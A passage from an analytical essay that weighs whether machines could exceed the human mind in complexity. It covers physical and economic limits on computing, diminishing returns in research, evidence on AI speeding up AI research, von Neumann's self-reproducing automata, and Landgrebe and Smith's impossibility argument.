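| Lloyd's limit, one kilogram | 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 5 × 10³² | 5 × 10²⁶ | 63 |

At its present pace of growth, AI computing would reach the most that all the sunlight on Earth could power under Landauer's limit in the 2050s. Growth at this pace is therefore likely to end within a few decades, early in the forecast's period of 100 to 400 years. Yet every limit in the table is at least millions of times the cautious estimate for a brain.

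Lloyd's limit is of little practical use. To reach it, a computer would have to convert all its mass into energy for computing, and a litre of radiation with that much energy would have a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees. Ordinary computers are far slower because nearly all their energy remains in the mass of their particles, and because they use billions of electrons to store each bit. Some small quantum computers already change single bits as fast as the energy involved allows, but Lloyd stresses that people may never build a large machine that comes close to the limit.

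The speed of light also limits how large a machine can be while still acting as one system. Ho and colleagues note that light travels only 16 centimetres during one cycle of an H100 chip's clock. Distant parts of a data centre therefore can't respond to each other within a cycle. This restriction is mild by the brain's standards, because neurons affect each other over about a thousandth of a second, and light travels 300 kilometres in that time.

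### Reversible computing

Landauer's principle applies only when a computer discards information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could come from any of three pairs of inputs, so the gate has lost information. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Its output always determines its input, so in principle it need not produce any heat.

Lloyd describes a gate that computes AND without losing information. It has three inputs and three outputs, passes the first two inputs through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third input starts at 0, the third output is the AND of the first two. Applying the gate again restores the original inputs. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that computers could carry out any calculation in reversible steps like this one. Such a machine keeps its intermediate results, copies out the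 answer, and then runs backwards to return its memory to its starting state without erasing information.

A computer of this kind could exceed both Landauer limits in the table, but it would need extra memory for intermediate results and extra steps to undo them. Its circuits also have to move charge slowly to avoid wasting energy, so it needs more hardware to do the same work in the same time. Correcting errors still produces heat, because the machine has to erase the information about what went wrong.

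Ho and colleagues leave reversible designs out of their forecast because chipmakers would have to redesign their circuits substantially to use them. The forecast that machines will become many times more complex than a mind does not depend on reversible designs, since conventional computing has enough room to improve.

### Heat, power and money

Conventional chips will become hard to improve well before they reach Landauer's limit. Ho and colleagues estimate how efficient they can get by adding the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them. A reliable transistor needs roughly 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum for each switch. The wires are harder to improve, because the charge that a given length of wire holds at a given voltage has barely changed since 2007. Engineers can shorten the wires or lower the voltage, but at very low voltages a transistor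 no longer switches off properly.

"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule for the maximum efficiency of CMOS chips, about 200 times that of an H100 after adjusting for precision. The estimate could easily be five times too high or too low. The efficiency of computers doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and has doubled about every 2.7 years since. At the slower pace, chips would reach the estimated limit in about 21 years.

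Power supply could become a problem sooner. The AI chips that Epoch AI tracks would draw over 10 gigawatts before cooling and other overheads, while the world generates about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. After about ten years of growth at that pace, a one-gigawatt data centre would need all the electricity the world now generates.

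Money will probably limit growth before physics does. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts spending on AI chips and data centres at nearly $1 trillion per year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Spending by the largest cloud companies has been growing by about 70% per year. If total spending grew at that rate, it would reach 10% of today's world output in just over four years and all of it in under nine.

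The leading AI companies have been growing faster than the industry, partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. That source of growth will run out too. In Epoch AI's example, two companies start with 20% of all AI computing and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples. Within five years, their share reaches about 80%. Epoch AI concludes that computing cannot keep growing at this pace unless AI greatly speeds up the economy.

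A limit on spending would slow growth without stopping it. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a fixed budget would still buy more computing every year, as long as researchers can afford to keep finding improvements. The cost of electricity would eventually limit these gains. Ho and colleagues calculate that five years of power for an H100 cost about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price in 2023. If chips became ten times cheaper without becoming more energy-efficient, electricity would make up half the combined cost.

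Even within these nearer limits, the forecast could come true if complexity is measured by computing power. A one-gigawatt data centre with the best chips that Ho and colleagues expect could perform about 10²⁴ FLOP/s. That equals a billion brains at the middle estimate and 1,000 at the cautious limit. Building it would require no new physics and only a few more decades of progress at the pace since 2000, and running it would take no more electricity than a large city uses.

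### Which measures would rise

More hardware does not raise every measure of complexity. More transistors mean more parts, more computing power means a machine could do the work of more brains, and more storage allows a longer description if people fill it with data that are not copies. Software growth affects description length more directly, because programmers usually try not to repeat code.

Chaisson's energy rate density could rise or fall, depending on how efficient the new machines are. Integrated information would stay close to zero as long as computers keep their conventional design.

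It is less clear how far extra computing power makes behaviour more complex. Edge's *How Fast, How Small, and How Powerful?* (2001) reports Lloyd's hypothesis that everything worth understanding about a complex system lies in how it processes information. If so, the physical limits on computing are also limits on complexity, but only upper limits, because a fast computer can spend all its time on a simple calculation.

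The strongest trend in AI behaviour is the rise in METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete by how long they take a person. At its recent pace, it would rise from 27 hours to 80,000 hours, a forty-year career, in about three and a half years. After that, METR could no longer time one person on the tasks, because many would take longer than a lifetime.

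## Whether rising complexity slows further progress

Progress could slow long before it reaches any physical limit if each gain makes the next one harder. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft who funded brain research, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the best-known argument of this kind in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They were responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machine intelligence to surpass all human intelligence combined by about 2045, an event he called the singularity.

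### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves reasoned in three steps:

1. Faster hardware is not enough, because a machine as intelligent as a person also needs far better software.
2. Nobody can write that software without a deep scientific understanding of how the mind works.
3. Such understanding gets harder to extend as it grows, because each discovery about the brain reveals more to explain and calls for more specialised knowledge.

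They named this growing difficulty the complexity brake, and concluded that software would fall behind hardware and that 2045 was too early for the singularity. They did not think the brake would last forever, because the brain is "a finite set of neurons" and new complications must eventually run out. Wladawsky-Berger (2015) largely agrees with the article and quotes it at length, including this concession. They expected people to still be wondering at the end of this century whether the singularity was near.

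*The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) argues that the brain gets harder to understand as we learn more about it, and neuroscience since then fits that description well. A map of a cubic millimetre of cortex revealed cells that were hard to classify, and imitating a single neuron took hundreds of artificial ones. But AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) points out that the 2011 article never measures how fast brain science or AI is moving. Without that measurement, we can't tell whether the singularity will arrive by a given year, even if we know that progress is slow and there is a long way to go.

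Kurzweil replied a week later in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He objected to the idea that evolution had shaped every structure in the brain separately. He estimated that the compressed genome holds only about 50 million bytes of design information, half of it for the brain. A plan that short can produce 100 trillion connections only by repeating itself. The cerebellum repeats one arrangement of neurons billions of times, and he believed the cortex has about a billion similar units for recognising patterns. Scientists would therefore need to understand each arrangement only once.

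His figure for the genome is doubtful, since real compression programs produce files more than ten times as large. His point about repetition holds even with a larger figure, but a short plan can be hard to understand. For example, Rule 30, the cellular automaton that Finzi and colleagues' models failed on, can be stated in 8 bits.

The claim that software needs a theory of the mind has held up worst. Companies train AI models that can write programs and prove new theorems, even though neuroscientists still cannot explain how a brain does either. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, raised this objection within days of the article. He was thinking of scanning and simulating brains, which has so far produced nothing comparable, but he was right that engineers could build capable systems without understanding them.

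Allen and Greaves also considered AI that was not based on neuroscience. They expected rising complexity to slow progress there too, because such AI would need many discoveries and "some new Nobel-quality theories". In 2024 John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics for their work on neural networks, but they had done that work in the 1980s. Later progress did need new ideas, such as the transformer, the 2017 design behind most language models, but those ideas came faster than Allen and Greaves expected.

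### Naam's square law

The novelist and technologist Ramez Naam made a different argument, about the difficulty of design, in two guest posts on Charlie Stross's blog. He defined intelligence as the ability to do AI research, and argued that creating a mind of intelligence 2 is probably more than twice as hard as creating one of intelligence 1. Hertling (2014) wrote a friendly rebuttal, *The singularity is still closer than it appears*.

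Naam's model was computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard. Even with the fastest and least accurate methods, doubling the size of the problem makes the calculation take four times as long. If designing minds follows the same square law, Naam wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. This is because doubling the designer's ability multiplies the intelligence of the design by only √2, or 1.41, which is about 70% of 2.

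That example contradicts itself, because the team, with an intelligence of 1, has already built a mind of intelligence 2. In his second post Naam started from that assumption instead. A mind of intelligence 2 is then four times as hard to create as a mind of intelligence 1, and the team managed it, so one unit of ability is enough for four units of difficulty:

next intelligence = √(4 × present intelligence)

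The team's AI scores 2, its successor 2.83, and the next two 3.36 and 3.67. Each generation is more intelligent than the last, but the gains shrink and the scores never pass 4. Naam reported that a reader had tried several laws in a spreadsheet and found a similar ceiling in almost every case where difficulty rose faster than a straight line.

Gwern gives several replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. An AI never has to settle for a worse successor, because it can copy itself. The ceiling also depends on every generation having the same computing power, and Naam acknowledged that his calculation left out new hardware. If we add hardware that doubles with each generation, and assume that the design work a generation can do is proportional to its intelligence multiplied by its hardware, the series becomes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on without a ceiling, because the extra hardware exactly cancels the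 square law.

Gwern also argues that problems which are intractable in theory are often manageable in practice, because a nearly perfect answer will do. For example, the difficulty of finding the shortest route through a list of cities rises very quickly as the list grows, yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. Naam mentioned protein folding as another problem that can be exponentially hard. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which had learned from known examples, predicted the folded shapes of many proteins without simulating the physics step by step.

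Finally, small advantages can have large effects. Based on their ratings, the best chess program of 2016 would have scored about 94% in single games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and won 99.8% of five-game matches. Gwern thinks the same pattern holds for brains. A person has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat and is probably not 113 times as intelligent by any sensible measure, but people, unlike cats, have changed the planet.

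These replies are strong arguments against the claim that steep scaling would keep AI close to the human level. They support a forecast about complexity less well, because a program can win more chess matches without being more complex. Naam's ceiling is also less restrictive than it appears, because the unit in his model is a whole research team, and four times a team's ability may be far more than ten times one person's.

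### Research gets more expensive

Economists have measured how much more research it takes to sustain technological progress. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the growth rate of various technologies with the research effort behind it. They measured effort as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, which gives an effective number of researchers. By the 2010s, keeping transistor counts doubling every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in the productivity of research on crop yields and medicine. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

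Chip progress did not slow during those four decades, because companies kept hiring researchers. Research effort rose 18-fold over roughly twenty doublings, so each doubling took about 15% more research than the one before. Another century at the same pace would require about 800 times today's effort, which human researchers could not supply.

The size of the decline depends on measuring progress in percentages. Each doubling adds as many transistors as all earlier doublings combined, so the research needed for each added transistor has fallen sharply. Bloom and his co-authors were testing whether exponential growth can continue, and percentages are still the right measure for that.

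In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that whole societies get diminishing returns from complexity. They solve problems by adding offices, specialists and rules, all of which require energy and labour, and they make the easiest and most useful additions first. Rome's early conquests paid for themselves, but later emperors needed a larger army and bureaucracy just to hold what they had. Eventually more complexity brings so little benefit that a society becomes easy to topple. In a later study of patents, Tainter and two colleagues found that between 1974 and 2005 the average team of inventors grew by nearly half, while patents per inventor fell by more than a fifth.

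Tainter's account of collapse is hard to test because historians cannot measure the returns to Roman bureaucracy the way economists measure transistors. He also accepted that a new source of energy can support more complexity and delay the decline. His argument applies mainly to the economy that pays for the machines, and it gives a reason why a society might stop building ever larger ones even if engineers knew how.

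For software, the classic argument is *No Silver Bullet* (1986) by Fred Brooks, who had managed a large operating system project at IBM. Brooks separated accidental difficulties, which come from slow computers or awkward programming languages, from essential ones, which come from deciding exactly what a program must do in every case. Better tools remove only the accidental difficulties. If these take up half of a programmer's time, a perfect tool would at most double productivity. For a tenfold gain, they would have to take up at least nine-tenths. Brooks thought they took up less than that, and predicted that no single invention would bring a tenfold gain within ten years.

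He also explained why software gets harder as it grows. Because programmers avoid repeating code, a larger program has more distinct parts, and the number of ways those parts can affect each other grows faster than the number of parts.

Brooks was writing about tools that people use. An AI agent that works out what a program should do takes over some of the essential difficulty, so it is more like an extra programmer than a better tool. AI companies have begun to publish evidence on how much of that work agents can take over.

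### Modules and standards

Engineers limit complexity by dividing a machine into modules that meet at fixed interfaces. Simon illustrated the advantage with two watchmakers whose watches have a thousand parts each. The first builds each watch in a single run, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever he stops to answer the telephone. The second builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger unit, and ten of those into a watch, so an interruption makes him lose only the unit he is working on. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time they add a part, the first watchmaker takes thousands of times as long to finish a watch as the second.

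Standards let people who never meet use this method. A keyboard maker needs to know the USB standard, but nothing about the computers its customers own. Modules reduce the number of possible interactions, as they did in Koch's count of groupings. A thousand parts form 499,500 pairs, but dividing them into a hundred modules of ten leaves only 9,450 pairs to check, counting pairs of parts within each module and pairs of modules.

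Making parts replaceable can reduce a machine's performance. A laptop with its memory in the same package as the processor is usually faster and uses less power than one with replaceable memory, because the designers could fit the parts to each other. Manufacturers often accept lower performance because the machine is cheaper to design, test and repair. A machine with fewer connections between the same parts is less complex by Sinha and de Weck's formula. Customers pay for what a machine does, so a simpler machine will usually outsell a more complex one that does the same job. Useful machines may therefore stay simpler than engineers could make them, even as they become more powerful.

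Modules also make much larger systems possible, so they could raise or lower complexity overall. The internet could hardly have reached billions of devices if each had needed a custom connection to every other. Trained AI models face little of the pressure towards simplicity, because no engineer has to track how their parameters interact. A model can become more complex internally while its interface stays as simple as text in and text out.

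### AI research by AI

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses evidence like Bloom's to dispute the idea that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they far surpass people. He takes the 18-fold rise in chip research as a sign that later improvements will take more work than earlier ones. He adds that a research process can go no faster than its slowest essential step, and that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in chess and weather forecasting. These arguments count against a long acceleration, but even if Thorstad is entirely right, slower growth could still make machines many times more complex than a human mind by 2400.

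His evidence also comes from research done by people, whose numbers rise slowly, whereas AI systems that do research could multiply as fast as companies can buy chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the turning point as the moment when a small improvement in AI raises research productivity enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of the next improvement. This point therefore doesn't correspond to a particular level of intelligence.

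*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a rough estimate of whether AI progress will accelerate, a question two of its nine authors raised in a research note for METR (2026). They use an index that combines many AI tests into one score, and calculate that progress would become self-sustaining if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by more than 15%. Even if AI had already made research four times as productive, which they consider very likely too high, the gain would have been only 9% per point. On those figures, AI was speeding up research, but not by enough to make progress self-sustaining.

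Companies have since published more direct evidence. In November 2026 OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI also asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and separately how much of its staff. The median answers were 30% of the computing power and 40% of the staff.

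AI agents' success on research tasks does not translate directly into faster progress. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's research agents, notes that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the agents improved. It also reports that the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models still came mostly from people. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that people must spend time correcting.

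Brooks's arithmetic also applies to research. If agents did half of all research work instantly, research would go at most twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes the same concern, that hard-to-automate tasks take up a growing share of researchers' time as agents do the rest. Computing power for experiments could run short next.

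Google DeepMind looked for a speed-up in AI progress in October 2026 and found no significant one. According to the Russian report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), the company surveyed 12 senior staff and tracked an index built from 92 tests. The index had risen by 0.118 points per month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30% increase could be due to chance. AI wrote over three-quarters of the company's production code, yet about 88% of changes still needed a person's work. Google DeepMind's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing.

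At the end of November, however, the head of DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that the company was progressing faster because of advances in recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to develop its successors), according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). Google had released more models since the October report, so the trend may have changed. But an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, especially when the company is competing for customers. Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* reports that in October Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the industry was "pretty far from the end state" of self-improvement.

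The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic. METR examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks and found that its models' test scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's uncertain estimate that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it found no convincing sign of a bottleneck in the following year.

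Outsiders cannot check much of this. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, treats the findings as a serious warning, but notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR gave those answers very little weight.

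Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. In April 2026 Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. AI probably speeds up AI research too, by an amount that differs between companies and could be anywhere from slight to about double. A doubling would offset several years of rising difficulty at the rate Bloom and his co-authors found, but it would not show that the acceleration can sustain itself, because research could settle at the faster pace.

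### The difference a few centuries make

Allen and Greaves were arguing about 2045, and Kelly's forecast allows until 2426 at the latest. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. As before, suppose that an AI model's description must grow 10,000-fold to become ten times as long as the brain's, which takes 13.3 doublings. Suppose also that the first doubling takes one year from 2026, and that each later one takes r times as long as the one before. For n doublings:

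total years = (rⁿ − 1) ÷ (r − 1)

With no brake, r is 1 and n doublings simply take n years.

| Each doubling takes longer by | Growth by 2045 | Year it reaches ten times the brain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 520,000-fold | 2039 |
| 15% | 800-fold | 2062 |
| 25% | 230-fold | 2100 |
| 40% | 84-fold | 2242 |
| 50% | 56-fold | 2461 |

The 15% row shows roughly how chips would have progressed if research effort had stayed constant instead of rising 18-fold. Any brake of 15% or more would make a forecast for 2045 wrong. But even with a 40% brake, when the thirteenth doubling alone takes 57 years, complexity in the model passes ten times the brain's level well before 2300. Only the 50% brake pushes that date past 2426.

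The calculation assumes that doublings slow down but never stop, so it does not cover cases where progress reaches a ceiling. Under Naam's square law with fixed hardware, for example, machines never pass four times the level of the team that built the first one, however many centuries go by.

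## Whether people can build what they cannot understand or model

Artificial systems could never become more complex than the human mind if a maker could not produce anything more complex than itself. The mathematician John von Neumann examined this idea in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, which his editor Arthur Burks published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He noted that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. A machine that builds another also seems to need a complete description of its product and rules for assembling it, so it should always contain more than its product does. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) describes the same pattern in present-day engineering, where machines usually produce things much simpler than themselves.

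Living things suggest that a system need not be more complex than what it produces. They have offspring as complex as themselves, and over many generations some have had descendants far more complex than their ancestors. Von Neumann concluded that an automaton (a self-operating machine) can build others as complex as itself or more so once it has more than some minimum number of parts, and that one with fewer parts can build only simpler ones. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions for machines made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part, but he had no good estimate.

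He had no exact definition of complexity either. He preferred the word "complication", meaning "the potentiality to do things", but he expected a threshold even if one measured complexity only by counting parts.

### A machine that builds itself

Von Neumann imagined an automaton floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts. There were about a dozen kinds, including switches, girders, muscles, and devices that weld or cut. In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he combined three components:

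- The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from the loose parts.
- The copier, B, copies any description.
- The controller, C, switches the other two on and off in the right order.

The whole machine, A + B + C, also carries a description of A + B + C. It then reproduces in three steps:

1. C makes A follow the description and build a new A + B + C.
2. C makes B copy the description.
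3. C inserts the copy into the new machine and releases it.

The new machine is identical to the old one, including its description, so it can do the same. The design works because the machine uses the description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as an object to copy. Without a copier, the description would have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on forever. Cells also use DNA in both ways, although biologists didn't work out its structure until 1953.

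To make the machine build something else too, its designer adds another device, F, to the description. Each generation then produces both a copy of itself and an F. A random change to the description of F passes to every later generation, like a mutation. A change to the description of A, B or C usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce.

Von Neumann saw no paradox in a machine that builds something larger than itself, because the instructions supply the extra complexity. The intuition that a maker cannot build something more complex than itself is therefore roughly right only if the instructions count as part of the maker. The limit on what a deterministic program can print also allows complexity to come from outside the program. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, holds thousands of times as many bits as the code that trained it, and most of them came from text that no one at the company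 had to read.

Von Neumann showed in detail how a machine could reproduce, but left open whether its descendants would become more complex, partly because he had no clear definition of progress. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) points out that he showed how complexity could rise but did not explain what would drive it up. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* formally proves that a threshold exists, using a "generation rank" that in most cases falls from parent to offspring.

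Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, suggest that a threshold similar to von Neumann's applies to AI that improves itself. A system would cross it by forming and using a sufficiently complete description of itself, and they find no evidence that any language model has done so. They note that most attempts at self-improvement level off, sometimes after a few rounds, and that even the most advanced systems depend on tests that people design. If they are right, AI cannot yet keep improving on its own. But people and machines together have already passed von Neumann's threshold, since they build factories whose products go into better factories.

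### Does building require understanding?

The constructor in von Neumann's scheme follows a description without understanding it, but people might be unable to work that way if they first have to write the description. Gros (2011), in *Emotional control*, raises the possibility that a mind is always too simple to understand its own workings. A more intelligent mind could understand more, but it would probably need a more complex brain, which it would again be unable to understand. He calls this the complexity conundrum and wonders whether it explains why neuroscientists have found the brain so difficult to understand. He admits that this is a "handwaving and rather philosophical question".

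A person certainly could not memorise a whole brain. At 10 bits per second, reading a full description of its synapses and wiring would take between 6 and 30 million years. But engineers understand chips well enough to design them without memorising the position of every transistor. Understanding usually means knowing the principles and being able to look up the details. In his 1948 lecture, von Neumann explained that Alan Turing had proved that one fixed machine can imitate any other, even one twice as complex, given a description of it. A person with enough paper and time could do the same. It remains possible that no human could grasp the principles of the brain, but the only reason anyone has given to think so is the slow progress so far.

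Gros does not think the conundrum would stop people from building a mind, because they could use trial and error, evolutionary algorithms or brute-force copying. Three kinds of example show how far these methods can go.

The human brain evolved without anyone understanding it, so understanding is not strictly necessary to produce such a system. But evolution took billions of years and an enormous number of organisms. Gershenson observes in *Behaviour-based Knowledge Systems* that artificial evolution alone had not reached the higher levels of intelligent behaviour because it needed too much computing power.

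Engineers can build larger machine learning models without being able to explain most of what happens inside them. They understand the training procedure and can check the results, but they have to find out by experiment what a trained model can do, which makes it harder to predict when it will fail.

Large organisations divide the understanding of what they build among many people. In his 1958 essay *I, Pencil*, the American writer Leonard Read argued that nobody knows how to make even a pencil, because no one person can mine the graphite, fell the cedar, mix the lacquer and build the machines for each job. An airliner or a chip factory requires far more knowledge. This is weaker evidence than machine learning, since someone understands each part, but it shows that a group can build something no single member fully understands. Gershenson similarly argues that culture lets people today solve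 more problems than their ancestors could with practically the same brains.

In 1949, von Neumann suspected that engineers were close to the most complicated machines they could make without a much better theory of information. His main concern was errors. By his rough figures, a brain's neurons switch 2 × 10²⁰ times in a lifetime, so if any single error were fatal, each switch would have to be almost perfectly reliable. Brains survive because they work around faults, while the computers of his day stopped at the first one. He added that such predictions "can sound awfully ridiculous 5 years later". The computer he used as an example had 5,000 vacuum tubes, and Nvidia's Blackwell processor has about 40 million times as many transistors. Engineers have since made the parts far more reliable and added circuits that correct errors.

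### What artificial evolution shows

If people can build complex things by letting them evolve, it matters whether evolution in a computer keeps producing more complexity. Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing new, useful structures with no built-in limit on their complexity, although *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that they don't fully agree on the definition.

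*Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) describes an experiment in which neural networks controlled simulated robots that fought duels. Mutations could add units and connections to the networks. Over the first 200 generations, the number of connections in the dominant networks rose smoothly by 50%. From then until generation 500, it rose sharply, levelled off and rose sharply again. A larger network performed better at first, but evolution then took longer to tune it because it had more connections to adjust. Eventually only a still larger network could beat it.

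The researchers also ran the experiment with randomly assigned scores, so that winning duels made no difference. In that version, the simplest networks were much simpler than the dominant ones in the real contest, and the most complex were more complex. So selection kept extra parts when they helped a network win, rather than just adding parts wherever it could.

In other experiments, complexity stopped rising or never rose. Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, studied Polyworld, a simulated world of creatures with evolving neural networks. Selection favoured more complex networks under some conditions but kept complexity stable under others. *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (2026) reports a million-generation run that tested whether organisms' passive changes to their own surroundings would make complexity grow.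 Compared with a control, these changes were not enough.

Complexity can also rise without being useful. *Neutrally Evolving Interlocking Complexity in the Quandary Den* (2026) explains that if parts can be added without effect, there are always more working designs with n + 1 parts than with n. Random change therefore tends to produce larger designs, even when smaller ones work equally well.

*Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (2025) simulated human culture and found that technological growth became open-ended only past a critical threshold. In some runs, this growth was late, rare and slow. In others, it sped up until the technology exceeded the simulation's limit of 10,000 units of complexity. Growth required enough resources to discover new technologies and adopt them.

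These simulations are far simpler than an economy, so we can't use them to predict how complex machines will become. They do show that complexity doesn't rise just because a system can change and reproduce. Something has to reward it, and customers often reward simplicity instead.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

The most ambitious objection comes from Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the second edition of a book from 2022, argue that mathematics rules out a machine with human-level intelligence. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

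1. The human brain is a complex system, and so is the world people act in.
2. Computers can only run mathematical models.
3. To give a computer human-level intelligence, engineers would need a mathematical model that predicts how the human mind behaves.
4. Nobody can construct an adequate model of this kind for a complex system.
5. Therefore no computer will ever have human-level intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith list seven properties that together make a system impossible to model adequately. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) defines them in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* roughly as follows.

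| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Evolution | The system's parts, interactions and boundaries change over time |
| Element-dependent interactions | Different kinds of parts interact differently, and can change roles |
| Force overlay | All four basic forces of physics act together |
| Non-ergodicity | Averages over possible states don't predict the path of one system |
| Drivenness | A supply of energy keeps the system from settling down |
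| Context dependence | The border between the system and its surroundings keeps changing |
| Chaos | Tiny differences at the start can lead to large ones later |

The newest version of the argument relies mainly on non-ergodicity. In a non-ergodic process, the average over many cases is a poor guide to what will happen in one of them. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, illustrate this with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two is 1.05, which suggests a gain of 5% per round. But a win followed by a loss multiplies the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% per round. If many people start with $100 and play 100 rounds, the average result is about $13,000, but the typical player has about 50 cents left.

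They then apply this to machine learning. Training adjusts a model to fit past data, and the usual guarantees that it will do well on new data assume that both come from the same source. People and their surroundings keep changing, so the new data will always differ from the old, and a good test result does not guarantee that the model will do well on it.

This shows that a guarantee is missing, but not that every model must fail. People also learn from the past without any guarantee that it will prepare them for the future. The gamble is also a poor example of something impossible to model, since its rule fits in one sentence. Landgrebe and Smith accept that it is far simpler than a real complex system.

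Landgrebe and Smith don't claim that the mind is anything more than physical. Some of their opponents argue that a computer could simulate any physical system, including a brain. They answer that this is unproven, and that a simulation would need the right equations and the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles, which nobody could measure. This is a strong objection to simulating a brain particle by particle. It is weaker against simulations that describe whole neurons, although those have not yet reproduced human thought either.

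### Practical and logical impossibility

Smith's colleague Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that Landgrebe and Smith's book establishes at most a practical impossibility. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, by showing that such a program would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith say that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible in the same sense, but they offer no such proof. They often write that no "known" or "existing" mathematics can model a complex system, which leaves room for new mathematics. They do argue that mathematics will not advance enough, but they rely partly on the opinions of great physicists.

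Rapaport also rejects the premise that engineers need a model of the whole mind. Every model leaves things out, and so does human thought, because nobody could act if they had to consider everything. Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars would need reliability that only mathematical proof can provide. Rapaport thinks the cars would only need to have fewer serious accidents than people do. He adds that engineers build steam engines even though, on Landgrebe and Smith's own account, nobody can model one completely.

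Simon makes a similar argument about hurricanes. People have no fully adequate model of them, so if dealing with a complex system requires such a model, people can't deal with hurricanes either. If approximate forecasts are enough for people, they should be enough for a machine. He also distinguishes copying a particular thing from making another of the same type. A model may fail to predict where a particular storm will reach land but still behave much as hurricanes do in general. Similarly, a machine could have human-level intelligence without matching the thoughts of any actual person.

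Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, agree that partial models are possible and compare them to weather forecasts, which imitate the weather only in part. In a reply to their critics, they deny ever asking for perfection. They say nobody can explain how even a hungry parrot deals with a new situation without trial and error, so nobody knows how to imitate this at any level of accuracy. They also say that in the book they do not make Simon's argument about coping.

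The parrot is a fair example of something scientists can't explain. But people can build an ability without first modelling how an animal produces it, contrary to the reply's assumption. In machine learning, engineers specify a goal and a training method, and the training finds a procedure that they could not have written down.

### The argument and the AI of 2026

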